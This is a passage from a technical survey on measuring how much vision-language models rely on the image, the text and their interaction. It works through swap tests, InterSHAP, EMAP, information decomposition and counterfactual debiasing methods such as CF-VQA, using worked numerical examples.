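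The instructions can also be unusual. In the chart experiment, Ghosh and colleagues told the models that the two sources conflicted and that neither had priority, and asked for a single answer. A model in ordinary use gets no such warning, and it could point out the contradiction instead of choosing one source.

Each source is also less necessary when the image and caption agree. If the photograph adds 3 to the log-odds of "green" and a correct caption adds 4, the total is 7, and removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. If the caption instead says "yellow bananas" and subtracts 4, the total is −1, which favors "yellow". The photograph contributes 3 to the score in both cases, even though the removal test makes it seem unnecessary and the conflicting caption makes it seem to have no effect.

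An ordinary swap can also put the image and text in conflict. If the caption states the answer and matches the first photograph, it contradicts the second, so the second run tests how the model handles conflicting inputs. Using a neutral caption in both runs avoids this, but it measures the image's effect only when no text competes with it.

### Testing both the input that should matter and the one that should not

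Sometimes the user says which source to follow. Dassen and colleagues give the example of a purple frog with a caption that calls it green. Asked to go by the image, a model answers "purple", which is correct. To find out whether it will keep following the image, they make two edits, one at a time:

- **FLIP:** they change the frog in the image to orange and leave the caption alone. The answer should become "orange".
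- **STAY:** they change the colour in the caption and leave the image alone. The answer should still be "purple".

A model passes either test only if it answers correctly both before and after the edit, so neither score can exceed the model's accuracy on the same original examples. A model that always answered "purple" would pass STAY for this frog but fail FLIP.

The new value has to differ from both the old one and the value in the other source. If the edited frog were green, a model would answer "green" whether it followed the image or had switched to the caption. FLIP tests whether the requested input has the right total effect while the other input stays fixed, and STAY tests whether changing the other input leaves the answer unchanged.

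Dassen and colleagues tested three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on four datasets. When the prompt told the models to use the image, between 16% and 60% of the initially correct answers did not change to match an edit to the image. When the prompt told them to use the text, at most 25% did not change to match an edit to the text. In the everyday scenes, Gemma-3-4B was right 33.6% of the time when told to use the image, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers, and it passed FLIP only 15.0% of the time.

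A model may fail FLIP because it could not read the edited image, rather than because it followed the wrong source. In news videos, Qwen3.5-4B passed FLIP in 16.2% of cases with the full frame and in 36.4% when the researchers cropped the frame to the relevant region. The instruction was the same, so the improvement came from making the evidence easier to find. Zhou and colleagues' scoring rule would help, because it counts a failure only if the model can answer correctly from each version of the image without the competing text.

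### Models that a swap cannot tell apart

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a scan shows pneumonia, and "no" when a healthy patient's scan replaces it. If the change exceeds what harmless replacements produce, the answer depends on the content of the image. But the model may be responding to signs of pneumonia, or it may answer "yes" to any question about a patient who looks ill. Either kind of model can get a positive SSP from the opposite-label swap, because patients without the finding are often healthier in general.

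Changing the question helps show what the model is responding to. If the first patient has pneumonia but no fracture, a model that looks for the named finding should answer "no" to a question about a fracture, while one that responds only to illness will still answer "yes".

A third model could pass both tests without looking for either finding. It gives the ill patient's scan a score of 2 and the healthy one −2, then adds 1 if the question names pneumonia, which is common, or subtracts 3 if it names a fracture, which is rarer. It answers "yes" when the total is positive:

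| | Question about pneumonia | Question about a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patient with pneumonia, no fracture | 3, "yes" | −1, "no" |
| Healthy patient | −1, "no" | −5, "no" |

All four answers are correct, and swapping either the image or the question can change the answer, even though the model only adds a score for the image to a score for the question. The model fails on an equally ill-looking patient who has a fracture and no pneumonia. It answers "yes" to pneumonia and "no" to the fracture, as it did for the first patient, and both answers are now wrong. Detecting this failure requires pairing each scan with each question, using cases where the right answer depends on the combination.

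Even then, the inputs and answers aren't enough to determine how information about the scan reaches the final position. It could go there directly or pass through the positions of the question's words first, and either route could produce exactly the same answers.

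## Separating the image's, the text's and their joint contribution

Four runs are enough to tell, for given inputs, whether a model does more than add an image score and a text score. In the additive pneumonia model at the end of the previous section, swapping the scan lowers the score by 4 whichever question is asked.

In general, a researcher runs the model with both actual inputs, with only the image (plus a reference text), with only the text (plus a reference image) and with neither. The change from neither to both then splits into three terms:

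- image term: Y(v, q\*) − Y(v\*, q\*)
- text term: Y(v\*, q) − Y(v\*, q\*)
- interaction: Y(v, q) − Y(v, q\*) − Y(v\*, q) + Y(v\*, q\*)

The image effect, the text effect and their interaction add up to Y(v, q) − Y(v\*, q\*), because the other terms cancel. The interaction is also the image's effect under the actual text minus its effect under the reference text. In the additive model, this is 4 − 4 = 0. If the interaction isn't zero, each input's effect depends on the other input.

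### Shapley values hide the interaction

Suppose two models give "green" these log-odds for the photograph of green bananas, measured from the run with neither input:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Image only | 1 | 3 |
| Text only | −2 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the image | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of the text | 0 | 0 |

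The two models have the same Shapley values even though they use the text differently. In the first, the word "bananas" makes the answer "green" less likely, but the question also gives the photograph a much larger effect on the answer. The second names the colour in the photograph regardless of the text.

A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the first model, the image contributes 1 if it is added first and 3 − (−2) = 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 3. With two inputs, each Shapley value is the input's own term plus half the interaction. The text's Shapley value is therefore −2 + 2 = 0.

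*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) computes Shapley values for individual text tokens and image patches, adds up their absolute values within each modality, and reports each sum as a share of the total. Unlike tests based on accuracy, this works even when the model's answer is wrong. But the two shares always add up to 100%, so the interaction between image and text has no share of its own. With one token and one patch, a model that used only their interaction would score 50/50, as would a model that added two equal contributions.

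InterSHAP, a measure by Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, takes the halves of the interaction back out of the Shapley values. For two inputs, this recovers the three terms above. The score is the interaction's share of their absolute sizes:

InterSHAP = |interaction| / (|image term| + |text term| + |interaction|)

For the first banana model this is 4/7, or 57%. Wenderoth and colleagues tested the measure on a task where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs has a certain property (exclusive or, XOR), so neither input is useful alone. For a trained network, the measure was 98.0% on this task and 0.2% on a task where one input contained all the information. For a whole dataset, they average each term before taking its absolute value, so interactions of +4 and −4 on two halves of the data would cancel and the measure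 would be 0%.

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) predicts survival from tissue images and gene activity. Its worked example gives risk scores of 0 with neither input, 0.4 with the tissue image alone, 0.6 with gene activity alone and 1.05 with both. The interaction is therefore 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.05, or 4.8% of the total. The paper reports 2.4% because its formula counts only half the interaction and leaves the other half in the Shapley values. If the same formula was used for the paper's results, the reported shares of 3.0% to 4.8% are about half of what InterSHAP would give.

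### When the text term is a direct effect

In the fused-node graph, the question's natural direct effect compares runs with and without the question, both without the image and with the fused information K held at k\*. The text term is almost the same, except that the model computes K for itself:

text term = Y(q, v\*, K(v\*, q)) − Y(q\*, v\*, K(v\*, q\*))

If K returns to k\* whenever either input is missing, both values of K in the text term are k\*, so the term equals the question's natural direct effect. Likewise, the image term equals the image's natural direct effect. The interaction is then the total indirect effect through K, Y(v, q, k) − Y(v, q, k\*), plus any interaction between the two direct paths.

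If K meets the condition in the earlier example about the score of "yellow", the four runs give the exact contributions: 2 from the text, 1 from the image and −4 from their interaction.

An ordinary model may not meet the condition, because it still computes something from the question and a blank image. Suppose that combining the question with a grey rectangle lowers the score of "yellow" by 1.5. The text term is now 0.5 and the interaction is −2.5, although the question's natural direct effect is still 2. A researcher who used the text term to measure the language prior would underestimate the prior by three quarters, and couldn't detect the mistake from the four outputs. Leaving the image out doesn't guarantee the condition either, because some models then answer as if they had an image.

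### The interaction depends on the scale

Suppose the log-odds of an answer are −4 with neither input, −2 with either one and 0 with both.

| | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The image and the text each add 2 to the model's log-odds, whether or not the other is present. But adding the first input moves the log-odds from −4 to −2, which raises the probability by 0.10, while adding the second moves them from −2 to 0, which raises it by 0.38. Wenderoth and colleagues calculate InterSHAP from probabilities, which would give 58% for this model, whereas calculating it from log-odds would give 0%.

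Every model converts logits to probabilities in the same way, so an interaction that appears only in the probabilities is not evidence of how the model combined its inputs. Swift and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using the logarithm of the risk, because exponentiating turns sums into products. Log-odds are the better default for answers too. The rule that Barua and colleagues fitted to conflicting images and passages is additive in log-odds, but the same behaviour would look like an interaction in probabilities.

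With more than two possible answers, log-odds can also create an interaction. Suppose "green", "yellow" and "brown" all start with a logit of 0. The image raises the logit of "yellow" by 4, the text raises that of "brown" by 4, and neither changes that of "green". The effects of image and text are additive in every logit, but the log-odds of "green" against the other two together are −0.69 with neither input, −4.02 with either one and −4.69 with both, an interaction of about 2.65. This happens because once one of the other answers is far ahead of "green", raising the second changes the log-odds much less. Comparing "green" with one other answer at a time avoids this, because the log-odds are then the difference between two additive logits.

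### References that change the answer

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang et al., 2026) calculates the same three terms but generates the reference inputs instead of using blank or randomly chosen ones. Its method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), looks for a nearby image and text that would have led to a different answer. CMA needs the model's answer scores but not its weights.

1. Two diffusion models, which generate data by undoing gradual corruption, propose edits. One edits the image and the other edits lines or sentences of the text.
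2. The search favours edits that lower the probability of the model's original answer.
3. A candidate is acceptable if the answer changes, and stays changed when the researchers add noise to the image and reconstruct it several times.
4. For each of the closest acceptable candidates, the researchers run the four combinations of original and edited inputs. They average the results and split the log-odds of the original answer, against all other answers together, into the three terms.

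The method was tested on classifiers whose reliance on the image and the text was known in advance. Each input paired a picture of a coloured digit with a text record containing an unrelated number. One classifier was trained to identify the digit and another the number. The table shows the average shares of the image, the text and their interaction over 100 inputs per classifier, and how often each method ranked the correct modality first.

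| Method | Digit classifier: image / text / interaction | Number classifier: image / text / interaction | Right modality first (digit, number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 87.7% / 4.9% / 7.3% | 4.8% / 88.5% / 6.7% | 100%, 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% / 1.8% / 7.0% | 2.0% / 91.9% / 6.1% | 100%, 100% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% / 55.0% / none | 35.4% / 64.6% / none | 28%, 97% |

MM-SHAP gave the text the larger share in both cases, so its 97% for the number classifier is weak evidence that the method works. CMA and InterSHAP both passed. For the digit classifier, CMA assigns 12% to the text term and the interaction. Both would be exactly zero if the classifier's scores did not respond to the text, so the text still shifted the scores somewhat, even though it was useless for the task.

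Hasić and colleagues also planted shortcuts. In one set of digits, a small mark in the corner indicated a zero in 2% of the images. In a set of chest radiographs with reports, a hospital's mark on the image indicated an abnormal scan in 6% of studies. They then tested whether predictions that followed a shortcut had unusual combinations of the three terms. On the radiographs, the image's average share was 18.8% without the mark and 77.7% with it.

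The researchers measured detection by the probability that a shortcut case looks more unusual than an ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. CMA reached 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the radiographs, InterSHAP 0.985 and 1.000, and MM-SHAP 0.438 and 0.360. The generated references barely improved detection over InterSHAP, but they did show where the shortcut was, which InterSHAP can't do. The overlap between CMA's edits and the planted marks (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the radiographs, compared with at most 0.56 and 0.15 for the other methods. The detection test was small, with 10 to 15 inputs per group before the researchers removed cases where the classifier had not followed the shortcut.

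The last experiment used a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph, a description and five possible diagnoses. The text's share rose from 29.8% in the cases with the shortest descriptions to 52.7% in those with the longest, while the image's share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. The interaction's share ranged from 28% to 38%. Hasić and colleagues conclude that CMA correctly measured a shift towards the text. That is plausible, but nobody knows the model's true reliance in these cases, and the cases with long descriptions may differ in other ways. With five diagnoses, some of the interaction may also come from comparing one answer with all the others together, as in the example with "yellow" and "brown".

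The split between image, text and interaction can depend on which reference the search finds. The method doesn't require edits to both inputs, so an acceptable reference may change only the text. The original and reference images are then identical, so the image term and the interaction are zero by construction, even if an edit to the image would also have changed the answer. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the diffusion models, the permitted edits and the success of the search, and that a changed answer does not make an edit clinically realistic. They also note that a common shortcut may not look unusual, that most of their evidence comes from planted shortcuts, and that generating the references takes 45 to 71 seconds per input.

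### Removing the interaction to see whether accuracy falls

A large interaction between image and text doesn't necessarily help a model answer correctly. Hessel and Lee (2020) proposed a test for this, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* EMAP replaces a model's scores with the closest scores a purely additive model could give, then measures accuracy again.

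For a dataset of N image-text pairs, the researcher runs the model on all N² image-text combinations. The new score for a pair is the average score of its text over all images, plus the average score of its image over all texts, minus the overall average. Suppose a model gives 2 when a caption matches a picture and −2 when it doesn't. With a picture of a dog, a picture of a cat and a caption for each, every average is 0, so every new score is 0 and the scores no longer distinguish matches from mismatches. The additive pneumonia model's scores would not change.

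Hessel and Lee first applied EMAP to LXMERT, a vision-language model, on two sets of questions designed to require both the image and the text. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. They then tried seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. Removing the interaction from the best model made essentially no difference on six of them and lowered performance by 2.4 points on the seventh.

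These results showed that a model capable of interaction can beat an additive one for reasons other than interaction, contrary to a common argument. On one sentiment task, the best model capable of interaction scored 80.9% and a separately trained additive model scored 76.1%. The better model still scored 80.7% with its interactions removed, so almost all of its advantage came from better use of each input separately. Swift and colleagues found something similar in tumour prognosis, where the three more accurate models had no more measured interaction than the least accurate one.

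A task can involve reasoning across the inputs even if accuracy doesn't fall. An additive score with a threshold can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no functions of one image property and one text property, including "both are present". Hessel and Lee also sampled over five million random logical functions with three properties per input and found none that an additive model could reproduce.

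EMAP and InterSHAP can disagree because InterSHAP measures how much the interaction between modalities affects a model's behaviour, while EMAP measures how much it affects performance. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network on random data, where there was nothing to learn. InterSHAP attributed 57.8% of the network's behaviour to interaction, but removing the interaction with EMAP changed its performance by only 0.6 points.

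### Measuring information instead of effects

Mutual information measures how much knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the answer across a dataset. Partial information decomposition divides it into four parts: redundant information, which is available from either input; information unique to the image; information unique to the text; and synergy, which is available only from both together.

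I(V, Q; A) = R + U_V + U_Q + S

The information from the image alone is R + U_V, and from the text alone R + U_Q. Together with the total information, that gives three equations for four unknowns, so the method needs one more definition. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) considers every joint distribution that preserves how each input separately relates to the answer. It defines synergy as the actual total information minus the lowest total among these distributions. For XOR, all the information is synergy.

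An input can carry information without affecting the model's output. The earlier model reads only the words "fever and cough" in the report. If the shadow on the scan always accompanied those words, a decomposition based on the records would count all the information as redundant between the scan and the report, even though swapping the scan would have no effect. Synergy also differs from interaction. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, point out that "both are present" involves moderate synergy, yet an additive score with a threshold can reproduce it.

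Xiu and colleagues applied the method to 26 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions. To find out what a model would answer from one input alone, they replaced the other input's vectors with noise. Their figures therefore rest partly on interventions, although they describe the method as correlational. On two of the four datasets, models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the image was missing, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74. The correlations were weaker on the other two, at 0.46 and 0.40.

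They take this as support for their measure, but it doesn't show that synergy (S) measures fusion specifically, rather than any use of the image. Once the question is known, the image adds U_V + S of information, and they found U_V to be consistently small, so synergy contains nearly everything the image adds. The question format may be one reason U_V is small, because a photograph alone can't indicate whether the answer is option A or C.

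The results also depend on what counts as an input. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) found that in the last layer of LLaVA, about 82% of the information about the answer was unique to language and less than 2% was synergy. They measured the vectors at the question's positions in that layer, which had already taken in information from the image, so the 82% does not necessarily mean that the model relies on a language prior and hardly uses the image. Wu and colleagues interpret the result as visual information translated into the language model's terms. We would also expect this result if the model had fused the image and text in earlier layers.

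Low synergy can also occur because the questions don't require combining the modalities. In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models music videos and questions meant to require both picture and sound. In the largest Qwen model, synergy was 0.32, compared with 1.42 for information unique to the picture. Removing the sound lowered the three models' accuracy on these questions by only 1.6 to 4 percentage points, so either the models made little use of the sound or many of the questions could be answered without it.

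Some summary scores leave out synergy. Amit and colleagues define a modality's contribution as its share of the unique information. In their tests on synthetic data, each input scored about 50%, whether the two inputs were added or multiplied. For XOR, neither input has any unique information, so the score would be zero divided by zero.

### From interaction to fusion

Researchers now use interaction scores as evidence that a training method improves fusion. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a new training objective raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on one dataset, and calls this strong evidence of richer interactions between modalities. *InfMasking* (2026) reports a rise from 0.25% to 8.91%, but describes it only as a higher share of interaction in the settings tested.

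Such a rise can occur without any fusion. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 0 with neither input, 1 with either alone and 2 with both. The model only adds the inputs' effects, but its InterSHAP, calculated from probabilities, is 15%. If further training makes the model more confident by multiplying all its log-odds by 4, InterSHAP rises to 33%. Either input alone now raises the probability to 0.98, so the second can add almost nothing, and this shortfall counts as interaction. This saturation may also explain why Wenderoth and colleagues measured an InterSHAP of 38.6% on data where both inputs contained the same information and either was enough.

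A presence gate, where the model uses only whether a real image is present, also produces an interaction. Suppose a model's log-odds of "pneumonia" are −4 whenever the image is grey. With any real scan, they are 3 if the report mentions fever and −1 if it doesn't. If the references are a grey image and a report without fever, the interaction for a scan and a report with fever is 3 − (−1) − (−4) + (−4) = 4. If the reference image is another patient's scan instead, the interaction is 0, because the model responds to all scans in the same way.

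The choice of reference can also cause the opposite error, in which the analysis misses fusion. Parcalabescu and Frank describe a model that has to decide whether a caption matches a picture. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, it compares the two and correctly answers "no match". It still answers "no match" if a blank image replaces the dog, and probably also if the caption or both inputs are blank. The image, text and joint terms are then all close to zero, even though the model reached its original answer by comparing the inputs.

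Using average inputs as references can also hide fusion. Suppose a model multiplies an image score by a text score, and both scores are 11 for the actual inputs and 10 for the references. The image and text terms are then 10 each and the interaction is 1, or 4.8% of the total, even though the model only multiplies the two scores. With reference scores of 0, the interaction would be 100%. This may be relevant to the most accurate model that Swift and colleagues tested, which multiplies image and gene features before making its prediction. Using average inputs as references, they measured only 3.7% interaction and concluded that the model mostly adds separate signals. For another of their models, using zeros instead of averages raised the measured interaction from 3.0% to 12.1%. They attribute this rise to unnatural inputs, but average references can also understate interaction, as the product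 example shows.

An effect that changes direction is better evidence than a large interaction score. Suppose a researcher shows a model the green bananas and the ripe ones, and asks about each, "Are the bananas green?" and "Are the bananas yellow?" The log-odds of "yes" are:

| | "Are the bananas green?" | "Are the bananas yellow?" |
|---|---|---|
| Green bananas | 3 | −3 |
| Ripe bananas | −3 | 3 |

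Replacing the green bananas with ripe ones lowers the score under the first question and raises it under the second. If a model added an image score to a text score, the swap would move the score in the same direction under both questions, even if the sum then saturated. Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't remove the reversal, and a presence gate can't explain it because both photographs would pass. The direction of the image's effect must therefore depend on the content of the question. InterSHAP would be 50% for this table, lower than the 57% for the first banana model, whose scores contain no such reversal.

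## Estimating a direct effect with separate branches and subtracting it

No part of an ordinary vision-language model holds only the fused information, so Niu and colleagues built a model with separate branches. Their method, CF-VQA (counterfactual visual question answering), trains one network on the question, one on the image and one on both. When it chooses an answer, it subtracts the question's direct effect from the total effect.

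### Three branches and a constant

For every possible answer, the question branch gives a score z_q, the image branch z_v and the joint branch z_k. The more successful of two rules for combining them is called SUM:

combined score = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its logarithm is close to x when x is very negative and approaches 0 from below when x is large, so raising an already high sum barely changes the combined score.

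Training minimises three losses, one on the combined score, one on the question branch alone and one on the image branch alone. Each penalises a low probability for the correct answer. The joint branch has no loss of its own. If the question branch can predict "yellow" from the word "bananas", the joint branch has less to learn from that example, which encourages it to specialise in information that the question doesn't contain.

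When a branch lacks an input it needs, a learned constant, c, replaces its score. The constant is the same for every answer, which amounts to guessing among all answers with equal probability. A fourth loss adjusts only c, pushing the answer probabilities computed without the image toward being about as concentrated as those computed with it.

Without the image, both the image branch and the joint branch return c, and the combined score is log σ(z_q + 2c). Subtracting the question's natural direct effect from the total effect therefore leaves

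total indirect effect = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c)

CF-VQA gives the answer for which this difference is largest.

### The bananas by hand

Suppose the photograph shows green bananas, the question asks for their colour and c is 0. The scores are invented.

| | "Yellow" | "Green" |
|---|---|---|
| Question score | 3 | 1 |
| Image score | 0 | 0 |
| Joint score | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3 | 2.5 |
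| log σ(sum) | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| log σ(question score + 2c) | −0.05 | −0.31 |
| Total indirect effect | 0 | 0.23 |

The usual rule picks the answer with the highest combined score, which is "yellow" at −0.05. CF-VQA picks "green" because the photograph adds 0.23 to the score "green" had from the question alone and adds nothing to the score of "yellow".

The result depends on c. If c is 5, the subtracted terms are log σ(13) and log σ(11), which are both practically 0. The total indirect effects are then −0.05 and −0.08, and "yellow" again has the higher value.

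Niu and colleagues argue that a very negative c also leaves the bias in place, because the subtracted term goes to minus infinity for every answer. They replace that term with one large negative constant. But while c is finite, the term differs between answers. If c is −5, the term is about −7 for "yellow" and −9 for "green", so the total indirect effects are 6.95 and 8.92, and "green" scores clearly higher.

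A very negative c can overcorrect. Suppose "purple" has a question score of −4 and a joint score of −1. With c at −5, its total indirect effect is 8.99, so it ranks above "green", even though the question and joint branches both score "green" higher. With c at 0, "purple" ranks last.

### RUBi and Learned-Mixin

RUBi and Learned-Mixin, the earlier methods without an image branch, discard the question branch when answering and rank answers by the joint score alone. Niu and colleagues show that this gives the same order as ranking by the pure indirect effect, which holds the question at its reference value. CF-VQA instead uses the total indirect effect, which keeps the actual question in both terms of the subtraction.

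The choice matters because a question also supplies legitimate information. "What colour" rules out answers that are not colours. During training, RUBi multiplies the joint score by σ(z_q), so its total indirect effect is

(z_k − c) × σ(z_q)

Suppose "green" has a joint score of 1.5 and a question score of 1, while "large" has a joint score of 1.6 and a question score of −6. RUBi discards the question scores and answers "large". With c set to 0, the total indirect effect is 1.5 × 0.73 = 1.10 for "green" and 1.6 × 0.002 = 0.004 for "large".

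Switching RUBi to the total indirect effect raised its accuracy on VQA-CP v2, a test described below, from 47.11% to 54.69%. The same change improved Learned-Mixin by over 8 points, but only with the constant that did best on the test set, because training failed to find a good one.

### A test with changed answer frequencies

VQA-CP v2 re-splits the VQA v2 dataset so that the frequent answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A model that has memorised the usual answers from training should do badly on the test set. The table gives the accuracy of S-MRL alone and of CF-VQA with S-MRL as its joint branch. S-MRL is a small question-answering network that predates vision-language models built on large language models.

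| Questions | S-MRL | CF-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2, all | 38.46% | 55.05% |
| VQA-CP v2, yes/no | 42.85% | 90.61% |
| VQA-CP v2, number | 12.81% | 21.50% |
| VQA-CP v2, other | 43.20% | 45.61% |
| VQA v2, all | 63.10% | 60.94% |

In 2020 this was the best result on VQA-CP v2 among methods that did not generate extra training examples. Judging from the accuracies, yes/no questions make up about 29% of the test, so they account for roughly 14 of the 16.6 points of improvement. Questions about the colour of bananas fall under "other", where accuracy improved by 2.4 points.

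Much of the improvement came from training rather than from the subtraction. Niu and colleagues measured 37.09% accuracy when they reran S-MRL. Training with all three branches and answering from the joint branch alone raised this to 48.27%, and the subtraction added the remaining 6.8 points.

The subtraction works only with a suitable constant c. Niu and colleagues use the same value of c for every answer. When they instead used values that followed the answer frequencies in the training data, accuracy was 38.06%, no better than S-MRL without any correction. When they let training choose a separate value for each answer without constraint, accuracy was 27.52%. Because c stands for the reference value of the fused information, each of these three choices defines the direct effect differently. Niu and colleagues defend the uniform value by its accuracy and by comparing it to a person guessing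 without any information.

Damien Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, objected to how researchers used VQA-CP. Many methods exploited the dataset's construction, which makes common training answers rare in the test set. Researchers also tuned their methods on the test questions. They measured performance on ordinary data only after retraining on ordinary data, so the published accuracies on VQA-CP and on ordinary data came from different models. Teney and colleagues found that even a method that produced random answers could beat the best published results on some question types.

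A method could exploit the reversal without using the images. In a hypothetical dataset where 90% of the answers to "Do you see a ..." are "yes" in training and 90% are "no" in the test, a model that always gives the rarer training answer answers 90% of these test questions correctly.

CF-VQA's yes/no results fit this pattern. Its accuracy on yes/no questions was 66.24% on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training data, and 90.61% on the test questions, whose frequencies differ. A model that based its answers on the image should do about equally well on both. The 24-point higher accuracy on the test questions suggests that subtracting the question's score often made the model answer against the prior, which raises accuracy on this test.

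### The effect belongs to the ensemble

CF-VQA calculates a natural direct effect exactly, but only for the ensemble that Niu and colleagues built. The question branch is a separate network with its own weights, and its score of 3 for "yellow" measures how well that network can predict the answer from the question. The score doesn't measure how much S-MRL relied on the question before Niu and colleagues added the other branches, or anything about a model such as LLaVA or Qwen.

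Even within the ensemble, the direct effect may not include the whole language prior, because the joint branch also receives the question and nothing forces it to use the image. Suppose the joint branch gives "yellow" an extra 2 points for every photograph of bananas, whatever their colour. CF-VQA would count those 2 points as fused information and leave them in the total indirect effect. A researcher could detect this by giving the joint branch the same question with other photographs and checking whether its score for "yellow" changes.

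### Sentiment, databases and misinformation

Later researchers kept the three branches and changed the task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Based on Causal Reasoning*, classify posts with a picture as positive, neutral or negative. They use the SUM rule with four constants instead of one, and they want to remove the direct effects of both the text and the image. Their final score is

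2 × Y(both) − Y(text only) − Y(image only)

This subtraction does not remove the direct effects. If we leave out the log-sigmoid, set the constants to 0, and let the text, image and joint branches contribute t, i and k, the formula gives 2(t + i + k) − t − i = t + i + 2k. The text and image still contribute their full direct effects, and the joint branch's contribution is counted twice. Subtracting both direct effects from a single total would leave only k.

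*Mitigating Modality Bias in Multi-modal Entity Alignment from a Causal Perspective* (2025) uses the subtraction when matching entries that describe the same person or thing in two databases. In this task the image is the shortcut, so the method subtracts the image's direct effect.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, use separately trained models to study the data instead of correcting a model. They ask whether a reader could recognise a piece of misinformation from its picture alone, from its text alone or only from both. They fine-tune an image-only, a text-only and a joint detector. Other models split the image and the text each into core content and irrelevant details, which gives the graph four single-input routes to the verdict. The combined output is the joint detector's output plus one term for each route. Each term is the tanh of a single-input detector's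 output, which lies between −1 and 1. Because the terms are only added, the routes can't interact, so the pure and total indirect effects are equal by construction. The route with the largest effect determines whether the example counts as image-biased, text-biased or balanced.

The researchers compared these labels with human judgments of 300 examples from each of two datasets. The causal labels agreed with people on 64.67% of the Fakeddit examples and 68.33% of the MMFakeBench examples. People judged 75% and 74% of the examples to be balanced, so labeling every example balanced would have agreed with them more often. A vote that combined the causal method with two others agreed with people on 79.33% and 83.33% of the examples.

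The labels also depend on the detectors. When Lin and colleagues replaced one detector at a time, agreement on MMFakeBench ranged from 44.00% to 70.33%, although the examples and the human judgments stayed the same. The method is supposed to measure a property of the example, but its labels also reflect what the chosen detectors have learned.

### One model in place of the branches

A large vision-language model can stand in for all three branches if a researcher runs it on different inputs. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, do this for sarcasm and sentiment. They make a version of the text without its core meaning and run it without the image, and make a version of the image without its important regions and run it without the text. Their simplest method then corrects the original probabilities p₀:

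corrected score = p₀ − α p_image − β p_text

A search over values between 0 and 1 finds the weights α and β that give the best F1 score on validation data (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found). The weighted difference is a practical correction, but it is no longer a total indirect effect, which would subtract the whole direct effect. A weight of 0.3 could mean that the direct effect is only partly harmful, that the edited inputs give a poor estimate of it, or that a smaller correction just happens to suit the validation data.

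Wu and colleagues also swap the names of the direct and indirect effects. In CF-VQA, the natural direct effect is the bias. Wu and colleagues treat the misleading details as the mediator, so their natural direct effect is what remains after the correction.

Their methods improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points across the two tasks and two fine-tuned models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B. The smallest improvement, from 71.02% to 71.52%, is within the variation between runs. The largest came from a version with three specialised copies of the model and a router that chooses among them. In the same comparison, the sentiment method by Chen and colleagues scored 67.12%, below both large models without causal correction (71.02% and 69.79%).

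### Treble Counterfactual VLMs

Li and colleagues aim to reduce hallucination in existing models by removing three "natural direct effects". With t for the text, v for the image and F for the fused information, and asterisks for altered inputs, these are:

- vision: Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v\*, F(t, v\*))
- text: Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t\*, v, F(t\*, v))
- cross-modality: Y(t, v\*, F(t, v\*)) − Y(t, v_null, F(t, v_null))

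In the last formula, v\* is a partly informative image and v_null is an uninformative one. The vision formula failed the labelling test in the section on causal graphs because F responds to the changed input. F also responds to the changed input in the other two formulas, so all three are total effects.

The cross-modality effect compares two images under one text, so it is not an interaction either. An interaction would require the same comparison under a second text. The version of the paper in the Findings of EMNLP 2025 keeps these definitions.

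The method doesn't calculate these differences in output. It looks for corresponding directions in the model's activations, using 50 images from the COCO dataset:

1. For vision, the researchers hide random parts of each image and average the resulting image vectors. They take the difference between this average and the vectors of the original.
2. For text, a GPT model rewrites each caption to include false details. They take the difference between the activations for the true and the false caption.
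3. For the cross-modality effect, they compare image vectors for a black picture with those for no picture. No text enters this calculation.
4. In each case they extract the direction along which the 50 differences vary most, and add 0.9 times that direction to the activations at every layer and position.

The last step applies the same directions to every question. It does not isolate the route that bypasses fusion or subtract that route's contribution to a particular answer.

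The two versions of the paper define the differences with opposite signs. In the March 2025 version, Li and colleagues define the vision difference as masked minus original and the text difference as false minus true. The EMNLP version reverses both but still adds the result, and it reports identical scores for the two models that both versions test. The reversal probably corrects the notation. The sign matters for reproducing the method because one sign moves the activations towards the false captions and the other moves them away.

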